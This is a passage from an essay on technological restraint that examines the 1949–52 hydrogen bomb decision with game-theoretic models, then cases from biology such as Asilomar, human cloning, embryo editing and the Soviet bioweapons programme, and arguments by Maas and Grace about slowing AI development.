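The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to take four or five years from the end of the war. But officials and members of Congress reacted as if the test were a great surprise.

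Officials mostly proposed more uranium, more atomic bombs and more ways to deliver them. Lewis Strauss wanted a "quantum jump" to the Super instead. He was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the Super too, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

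At Strauss's request, the commission put the question to its scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although it gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. The committee still supported other nuclear weapons. The same report recommended more atomic bombs for battlefield use and strongly favoured work on the "booster", an atomic bomb in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission more efficient.

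The committee's members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six of the eight present, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed an annex saying that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the existing American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors on the ground.

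The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that the commission could not finally settle the question. Truman then asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb.

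McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The three advisers met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled. Acheson went back and forth between them to negotiate a joint recommendation, and as a concession to Johnson he removed a paragraph that would have deferred the decision on development. By then the Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded Truman. The three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

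Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, but nobody raised with him whether it would go ahead if the United States offered a mutual ban. Bundy found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, and Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side. Secrecy made things worse because George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, was supposed to think about the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman could have taken several more months, but he hurried because journalists had found the story and he wanted to decide before the public started arguing about it.

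When Truman gave the order, nobody knew how to build the bomb. Teller's original design turned out not to work. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised one that did, in which X-rays from a fission bomb compress a separate supply of fusion fuel and ignite it. An experiment in the Pacific that May confirmed that fusion could start under favourable conditions.

At this stage the scientists could have refused to take part, and some did for a while. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at wartime Los Alamos, wrote to a member of the commission in February 1950 that he could not in good conscience work on the weapon. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* that Bethe later joined in the hope of proving that the Super was impossible. Once the new design appeared workable, he decided that the bomb was "inevitable" and played a key part in building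 it.

The last chance to prevent the hydrogen bomb came in 1952. In May, a State Department disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer agreed to propose postponing the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, took the case to Acheson. Bush argued that a ban on thermonuclear tests could prevent the weapon only if it came before anyone had tested one. Acheson thought the programme had too much technical success and political support to stop, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test to allow time for a ban. Although Bundy had been the panel's executive secretary, he thinks that Acheson was almost surely right and that Bush's plea came too late. He believes the government may have missed an earlier opportunity when Fermi and Rabi made their proposal in 1949.

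Bethe asked for a much shorter delay. The test was due on 1 November, three days before the presidential election, and he feared politicians would use it to persuade voters that the country was now invincible. He said a delay of two weeks or a month would make an "almost unnoticeable" difference to the programme. Truman rejected the suggestion because he thought waiting for the election would let politics affect national security. The arms race did not require that date, and the president could have ordered a later one.

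The device, called Mike, exploded on schedule with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 1,000 times the yield of the first atomic bombs. It weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon. Officials expected to need about another 18 months to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

The Soviet Union first tested a design like Mike's in November 1955, three years after Mike, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Many Americans had concluded that the Soviets were less than a year behind, because in August 1953 they tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel. The article identifies that device as a large boosted fission bomb. According to York, it was probably smaller than King, a 500-kiloton all-fission bomb that the United States had tested in the same month as Mike.

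Stalin, and his successors after he died in March 1953, could have decided against building a hydrogen bomb, but there is no sign that any of them considered doing so. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates a Soviet study of the hydrogen bomb to June 1948, more than a year before the American debate began. The government brought in the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov had twice turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project because he wanted to stay in fundamental physics, but he went on to make what the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* calls the key contribution to the bomb of 1955.

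### When competition removes those who decline

The rival was real and already at work. Allan Dafoe's general theory of military–economic adaptationism explains why this might matter more than anybody's wishes. Societies compete in war and trade. If a technology gives its users a large enough advantage, a society that declines it will lose territory or wealth until the society either adopts the technology or is absorbed by a rival. Because all the survivors will have the technology, it will later seem that they had no choice, when in fact some societies chose differently and no longer exist.

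Under this theory, a government may detest a weapon and still build it because it expects to lose without it. Dafoe treats the theory as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which can also cover constructivist histories such as that of the bicycle. In the bicycle's case, selection came from riders and racing results rather than from armies and markets.

Competition forces a technology on everyone only if four conditions hold. The competition must be harsh enough to destroy or convert those who fall behind. The technology must be far better than the next best option, and it must give its advantage before a latecomer can catch up. The competitors must also be unable to agree on a limit and check that everyone observes it.

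The hydrogen bomb met these conditions only in part. The Cold War was a harsh competition, but most countries have never had a hydrogen bomb, and West Germany and Japan, under American protection, became rich without one. There was also a substitute, the 500-kiloton fission bomb, which Bethe had originally proposed as an alternative to the Super. A bomb of that size could already destroy the centre of any city. Historians and participants have disagreed most about whether a latecomer could catch up and whether each side could have checked that the other was keeping to a limit.

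No country had a hydrogen bomb in 1950, so competition had not eliminated anyone for lacking one. Truman was acting on a prediction about what competition would do. Such predictions can be badly wrong. President Roosevelt had made the atomic bomb a top priority because he feared a German bomb, but according to Bundy, Hitler was not trying to build one. Political leaders may be prone to this mistake. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that they and their soldiers often regard technology as transformative, and that military historians can make the same assumption without noticing.

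### The choice as a game

Game theory can show when the race argument is sound, and the same reasoning applies to two AI companies deciding whether to pause. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build the bomb. The table gives illustrative payoffs to the United States, and higher numbers are better. The Soviet payoffs mirror them.

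| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States builds** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is a world without the weapon, and the worst is to be the only one without it. Let *p* be the chance that the Soviet Union holds back. Then holding back gives the United States an average of $4p$, and building gives it $3p+2(1-p)=2+p$. Holding back is at least as good when

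$$4p \ge 2+p, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A government with these preferences wants to hold back, but should do so only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. Neither side has a reason to build if both are confident, but if both are suspicious, they both build, although each would have preferred a world without the bomb. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt.

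Now suppose that a monopoly on the weapon is worth 5 instead of 3. Building then gives $5p+2(1-p)=2+3p$, and holding back would be better only if *p* were at least 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so building is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides build and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help here, because even a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would build to get 5 instead of 4.

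We cannot tell from the history which of these games the two countries were playing, because two suspicious governments in the assurance game behave exactly like two governments in the prisoner's dilemma. Acheson's advisers all told him to assume that the Soviet Union was going ahead, which puts *p* close to zero, and building is then the right choice in either game. Beliefs about the rival's preferences also matter, not just beliefs about its plans. If Washington thinks that Moscow values a monopoly at 5, it will expect Moscow to build and will build too, even if Washington's own payoff from a monopoly is only 3.

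Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each side has a chance *d* of detecting a rival's bomb programme early enough to catch up, in which case both end up with 2. Building alone is then worth $5(1-d)+2d=5-3d$ on average, and holding back alone is worth $2d$. The game changes once *d* is above one third, because building alone is then worth less than the 4 each side gets if both hold back. If *d* is 90%, building alone is worth 2.3 and holding back alone 1.8, so holding back is the better choice if the rival has at least about an 11% chance of holding back too.

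Fermi and Rabi were in effect saying that *d* was high. The United States had detected the Soviet atomic test within weeks, from outside Soviet territory. The committee had also concluded that nobody could be sure a Super would work without exploding one. A country that broke the pledge could therefore have hidden its laboratory research, but not the test it needed before it could rely on the weapon. Bundy calls the idea a thermonuclear test ban and thinks one more discussion would have turned the minority annex into such a proposal.

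The booster complicated this plan. The United States intended to test one in 1951, and the whole committee, including Fermi and Rabi, supported it. A ban on every explosion involving fusion would have ruled out this test. If the ban had made an exception for boosters, both countries could have kept learning about fusion, and York thinks booster research would probably have led to the Super eventually. The United States would also have had to negotiate the limits of the exception with the Soviet Union, which had already rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

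### Could the United States have waited?

Detection is useful only if the side that held back can then catch up. Strauss wrote that there was no reason to believe the United States would have had time to do so if it had started after a successful Soviet test. York checked this by working out what would have happened if the United States had followed its advisers and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway.

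York assumes that the Americans would have continued with boosters and large fission bombs. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have set off a crash programme, because American scientists would have known at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the American programme had taken as long as the real one did from Truman's order to the Mike test, the United States would have followed in April 1956, about five months later. York thinks it would probably have been quicker, since by 1953 the scientists would have had results from the booster tests and much better computers. He argues that a gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because it usually takes years to get from a prototype to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

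York considers it more likely that the Soviet test would have slipped to 1957 or 1958, because Mike had shown Soviet scientists that there was a much better way to design a hydrogen bomb, and its fallout may have given them clues. This part of his argument is less secure. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, finds Sakharov's account of the Soviet design's origin puzzlingly ambiguous, although he was open about who had thought of the earlier designs. Declassified Soviet documents also show that the spy Klaus Fuchs had a closer connection with the hydrogen bomb than historians had realised. If the Soviet scientists did not need Mike, the worst plausible case becomes the likely one. York's conclusion still holds, since he thinks the United States would have been safe even in that case.

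If York is right, the payoff for holding back alone was more than 0. If it was 1.5, because the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs and would soon catch up, the threshold in the assurance game drops from two thirds to one third. Bundy accepts York's technical argument and calls Strauss's view "almost surely nonsense", but he doubts that any president could have acted on that argument. A Soviet breakthrough after the United States had unilaterally abstained would have done the president enormous political damage. A payoff of 0 may therefore have been about right for Truman, even if it was too low for the country.

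Sakharov had a more basic objection. In his memoirs, as quoted by EncycloSearch, he wrote that if the Americans had given up the hydrogen bomb, even temporarily, Soviet leaders would have seen it as "a clever feint" or as stupidity. Either way, he believed, Stalin would have pressed on and exploited the opportunity. He also dismissed the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, and thought American academics had been unfair to Teller. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside and later became the country's most famous dissident, so he had no reason to flatter Stalin or his opponents. But in 1950 he was a physicist in his late twenties who did not advise Stalin on strategy, so his view of how Stalin would have reacted is an informed guess.

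If Sakharov was right about what Stalin would have tried to do, the majority of the committee was wrong to hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. Acheson also doubted this at the time, and Bundy says that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for the hope. But York's calculation still holds, because it already assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. York was mostly addressing a different question from Sakharov, namely how much harm the Soviet Union could have done by going ahead.

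A test ban falls somewhere in between. Stalin might well have refused one, and the United States would then have lost a few months but learned something about his intentions. If he had accepted and then cheated, he would have had to carry out a test, and York's dates suggest that the Americans could have recovered. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, with no inspectors. By then Stalin was dead and both sides had large hydrogen bombs, so the treaty shows that such a ban can work, but not that the two countries could have agreed to one in 1950.

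York argues that the United States could have waited for more than three years at little risk. Waiting would have created a chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took more interest in arms control than Truman and Stalin did, would agree to do without the hydrogen bomb. He put that chance well below even, and in both of his detailed scenarios both countries still have the bomb by about 1958. The race argument is therefore much stronger as a prediction that somebody would build the bomb than as a reason to build it in 1950.

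### "Technically sweet"

Besides rivalry, the technical appeal of the work also moved the builders. In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. He explained why he had stopped opposing it: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He could not imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951.

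The new factor in 1951 was Teller and Ulam's elegant design. The Soviet Union already had the atomic bomb in 1949, and the committee had expressly considered then that the Soviets might build the Super too. The moral objection to a weapon of unlimited power was no weaker in 1951. Bethe too came round once the bomb seemed workable.

Other explanations are possible. Truman had settled the matter by 1951, so further opposition may have looked futile, and the Korean War had begun in the meantime. Oppenheimer was also testifying in his own defence and had good reason to present his earlier position as a technical judgment. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows him doing this. He said his opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, but when the government's lawyer read him the words "should never be produced", he had to admit he had signed them. A remark made under such pressure isn't a reliable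 guide to his motives, though he had little reason to invent "technically sweet", since it hardly makes him look better.

Edward Teller had been pressing for the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, since the early 1940s. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time and had no atomic bomb, so a Soviet lead cannot have been his original reason. But physicists who were drawn to the problem could not fund a nuclear test in the Pacific themselves. They needed President Truman's support, and the Soviet threat was the argument that persuaded him. A credible agreement with Moscow would have removed Truman's reason for building the bomb, even though Teller would still have had his own.

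## Genetic engineering: which experiments were held back, and why

The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 lost the argument within three months. Biologists have had more success. In the 1970s they persuaded one another to postpone some of the first experiments in genetic engineering, and since then almost nobody has tried to clone a human being or edit the genes of future children. People who think AI can be slowed often cite these cases. The strength of this evidence depends on what the biologists gave up and whether anyone powerful wanted it.

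### A pause of seven months

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a fairly easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, and other laboratories wanted to use it.

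In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where they did not already have it. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Most other work could continue.

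No law backed the request, but Berg later wrote that scientists universally followed it. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, their leaders knew each other, and several of the people most likely to do the experiments had signed the request.

The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some of them thought any restriction was an attack on free inquiry. Lawyers then explained how a court might treat a researcher whose bacteria made somebody ill, which seems to have made the scientists take the risks more seriously. The meeting agreed that most experiments should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and "biological containment", the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from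 the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but private companies were not bound by them. NIH began to relax them within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. One reason was that when NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, hardly any of the mice became infected.

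Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria under these rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for their genes that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Harvard team took its human DNA work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, the British military research centre, but got rat insulin because of contamination. Genentech, a new company, built its gene chemically. The rules were much less strict for synthetic DNA, and Genentech won the race in 1978. The rules affected who succeeded and by what method, but they probably delayed insulin by months at most.

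James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and thought the danger was imaginary. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody could show this in 1974, and some of the reassuring evidence came from tests that scientists ran while the restrictions were in force. The episode is good evidence that competing researchers can accept a short delay to a specific list of experiments. Nobody asked them to give up a whole field, so we can't infer much about whether they would.

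### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning humans and asked privately funded laboratories to hold off too. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against the practice for signature in 1998. Japan banned human cloning in 2000 and Britain in 2001, with prison sentences of up to ten years. China's criminal code now forbids implanting cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

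These laws did not amount to a worldwide ban. The US Congress could not agree on whether a ban should also cover cloning embryos for research, so it passed no law, and the states made their own rules. The United Nations divided over the same question and adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Yet in nearly thirty years nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, claimed a birth in December 2002 but never allowed a DNA test.

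The obvious objection is that nobody gave up much by forgoing human cloning. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a cloned baby offers a government no advantage over an ordinary one. The Mechanize founders dismiss cloning as a counterexample to technological determinism for roughly this reason.

Cloning was also very hard. The Roslin team made 277 attempts to get one lamb. Nobody cloned a monkey by the same method until 2018, when a team in Shanghai transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. For about twenty years, then, a doctor who ignored the law and tried to clone a human would very likely have failed. Technical difficulty has been a weaker explanation since 2018, because the method is now known to work in primates and still no known attempt on humans has followed. But the failure rate is still so high that any clinic would expect many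 miscarriages and probably some very sick children. The technical and moral reasons are hard to separate, because the failure rate is one of the main moral objections.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Gene editing changes DNA inside a living cell. Doctors already edit the blood or liver cells of sick people, whose children do not inherit those changes. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change.

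In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV. He had altered embryos for seven couples in all, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*, and a third child was born the next year. The medical case was weak, since fertility clinics could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, but none raised the alarm publicly.

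A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. China then explicitly banned implanting edited embryos in its criminal code. The authorities were strict, but they acted after the gene-edited children were born. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) describes a similar delay in a case that involved no embryos, where sanctions came the year after the child died.

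He Jiankui's experiment is a useful test of the inevitability claim. If only a taboo had been holding people back, others might have followed quickly once he broke it. A fertility clinic in Dubai did write to He within weeks to ask for training, and in 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. Eight years after the twins were born, there is no confirmed birth of an edited child from any other project.

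Some arithmetic helps to show how much this proves. Suppose *N* teams are able to break a norm and each has a probability *q* of doing so in any year. The probability that all of them comply for *T* years is

$$(1-q)^{NT}.$$

With 1,000 teams, each with a one in 10,000 chance of breaching the norm in a given year, the chance of no breach in ten years is about 37%. A breach is therefore more likely than not even though each team is very unlikely to commit one, so a single breach is weak evidence about the strength of the norm. The number of imitators is better evidence. If a breach inspires *R* others on average, and they occur by chance, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-R}$. That is 5% if *R* is 3, so the lack of imitators after He Jiankui's experiment is decent evidence against rapid spread. But it is 37% if *R* is 1, the level at which a practice can just sustain itself, so one case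 can't rule out slow spread.

The lesson for AI is limited. A norm that is broken once in a decade still protects nearly all children, but it would be useless against an AI system that could do irreversible harm the first time somebody built it.

In 1974 biology had only a few laboratories to persuade, as critics of the Asilomar comparison point out. By 2018, though, researchers all over the world were using CRISPR, and the other half of the procedure was ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A small number of specialists therefore cannot explain why so few people followed He's example.

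Safety concerns and weak demand can explain much of the restraint. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and Hunt (2026) notes in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that in embryos this can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a chromosome. An edit may also work in only some cells, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, so it cannot know what happened in the rest.

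Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease don't need embryo editing, because they can test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on a study of 19 disorders, that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The worldwide number is larger. Sickle cell disease may affect thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, but they are not the customers investors have in mind.

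### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Interest has grown as the tools have improved, as we would expect if poor safety was the main thing holding people back. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt describes two studies from 2026 in which it caused fewer chromosomal abnormalities in human embryos, although both teams still found mosaicism and edits in the wrong place.

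Companies had already begun to appear. In the summer of 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about the Manhattan Project, her venture to make gene-edited babies. Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, both in California, had similar ambitions. According to Cybertechmag (2025), Preventive co-founder Lucas Harrington said that most scientists he spoke to either accepted embryo editing as "inevitable" or were enthusiastic but hesitant. But Preventive had failed to arrange a collaboration with at least one key research group. The gene-editing specialist Fyodor Urnov answered "I encourage you to stop" when Tie's company approached him.

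Two of the three companies, Bootstrap Bio and Tie's, by then called Manhattan Genomics, soon closed. Both blamed money and internal conflict, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing. Neither closed out of restraint, and Tie promptly started another company, Origin Genomics. She showed reporters its New York laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration reviewing applications for trials.

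A reporter who investigated Preventive told KQED that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. The search shows that the company takes the American ban seriously, but also how little one country's ban can do if another is willing to host the work.

Patent holders can also restrict experiments. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related technique, prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline (the cells that pass DNA to descendants). A company that ignored this ban could face a lawsuit even where the law allowed the procedure. Non-profit institutions, however, do not need a written licence for their internal research.

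Scientific societies have mostly tried persuasion. In March 2019 a group of leading scientists, including Berg, asked nations to commit voluntarily not to approve heritable editing unless certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the director of NIH backed the idea but that stem cell scientists disagreed about it. In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. According to ISCT (2025), one of the three, they cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses and the lack of ethical agreement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. These organisations represent companies and doctors who treat existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could easily damage their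 field, so they had a practical as well as a moral reason to want restraint.

Governments have recently moved towards stricter rules. Japan's guidelines already forbade implanting an edited embryo but carried no penalty, as Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025) explains. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the ban takes effect in July 2027. Basic research on embryos can continue under government oversight. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and began a public consultation in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). No enforceable international rules exist, though *Rochester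 bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want them.

The restraint has lasted so far and has required little sacrifice, but enhancement could change that. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that disease is a poor reason to edit embryos, because so few couples need it, and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Many geneticists doubt that editing could produce one, since intelligence depends on a great many genes. If it ever could, parents would compete with each other, and perhaps countries would too. The ban would then come under a kind of pressure it has not faced before.

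### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union was among its first members, but it had recently set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company, to bring the new genetics into its weapons programme.

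The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Among other things, its scientists worked to make the germs that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. In 1974, Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists worldwide to defer several kinds of experiment, including this one.

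In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility for the outbreak in 1992.

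The treaty had no inspectors, and from outside, a plant that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. A country could cheat without doing anything as visible as testing a hydrogen bomb, which Fermi and Rabi had counted on being able to detect. Suspicion also encouraged cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their old sites in 1991 and found nothing.

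The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for anyone reassured by Asilomar. Biologists held back where they worked openly and no army wanted the results, but the Soviet government built a large secret programme with the same techniques where its army did want them. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but continued its programme, so the two countries' choices can't be explained by how little a nuclear power gave up by stopping.

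But the case also fits poorly with the race argument. The United States suffered no visible harm from holding back for two decades while its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated. The Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from its germ weapons. That may have been luck, since the two countries never went to war, but the United States did not have to choose between breaking the treaty and being defeated.

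### Maas's list of paths untaken

A handful of cases from biology could be exceptional. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has looked for restraint across the whole history of technology. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Maas put his list at about 160 candidate cases, but called it preliminary and said that many cases needed much more analysis. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to artificial general intelligence, and described these ratings as subjective.

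Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, later planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to be scattered over an enemy. Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb.

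The reasons for holding back a technology vary widely. In some cases officials worried about risk, cost or treaty commitments, and in others a rival ministry blocked the project. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas finds this variety encouraging because it means that technologies can stop for reasons other than technical failure, and that laws and institutions can influence the result in several ways.

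Some entries on Maas's list are not cases of restraint. For thousands of years, apparently nobody thought of the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are a much simpler explanation. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have since found that the shoguns controlled guns without abolishing them, and that peasants kept using them against wild animals. French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft had serious cost problems.

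Maas recognizes that motives are hard to untangle, but he warns that when a government drops a technology because of the risk, people later assume it would never have worked. A fair test is to ask what the decision-makers believed at the time. Berg and his colleagues pass this test because they postponed experiments they fully expected to succeed, while a company that closes because it has run out of money does not.

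The list of 160 cases also can't show how often people resist a tempting technology, because Maas looked for cases of restraint. Similarly, a list of simultaneous inventions can't show how often people miss an invention. The nuclear programmes are an exception, since they include the countries that went ahead as well as those that stopped. They suggest that restraint is common even with a decisive weapon, although several of the countries that stopped were relying on an ally's bombs.

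He finds the record of restraint imperfect but better than one would expect if states followed their rational interests, and he thinks this should make people somewhat less pessimistic about AI. He does not claim that restraint would be easy or that it is clearly desirable. He says restraint came more easily when a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. For example, AI companies can sell each new model to fund the next, whereas no one could have sold a partly built 10-gigaton bomb.

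### Katja Grace and costly restraint

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a more direct argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Many people who then feared that advanced AI might kill everyone worked almost entirely on making it safe and hardly discussed building it more slowly. They tended to dismiss slowing down as impossible, or possible only for a world government. Grace replied that it includes many ordinary measures, such as rules on risky experiments or researchers choosing other work, and that societies slow technologies all the time without a global agreement. She also questioned the race argument, since being first to build a machine that nobody can control is worth nothing.

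Grace's examples include recombinant DNA and human cloning, but strep A vaccines better answer the objection that people always give up little when they hold a technology back. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace puts the deaths from strep A at 500,000 a year worldwide. Even if a vaccine would have prevented only a small share of these, many people died because of the ban. AI Impacts later collected such cases in its Resisted Technological Temptations project, which studies technologies that people left largely unused despite large apparent benefits. Its subjects include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and trials in which volunteers agree to be infected so that researchers can test a vaccine.

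These cases show that societies can forgo something very valuable, sometimes for bad reasons. But the people harmed by the strep A ban were mostly patients who had no say in it and did not know what they were missing. The officials who kept it in place lost nothing, and might have taken the blame if a trial had gone wrong. The couples who would benefit most from embryo editing are in a similar position, because they are few and none of them wrote the rules.

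Much of the immediate loss from an AI slowdown would fall on the companies that build the models, their investors and governments that fear a rival, all of whom have a large say in the decision. By Grace's argument, they could still have reason to slow down if they come to believe that the technology endangers them too. Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971 for much the same reason, as the bacterium he meant to use lives in everybody's gut, including the experimenter's.

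## Smartphones and social media: changing course after mass adoption

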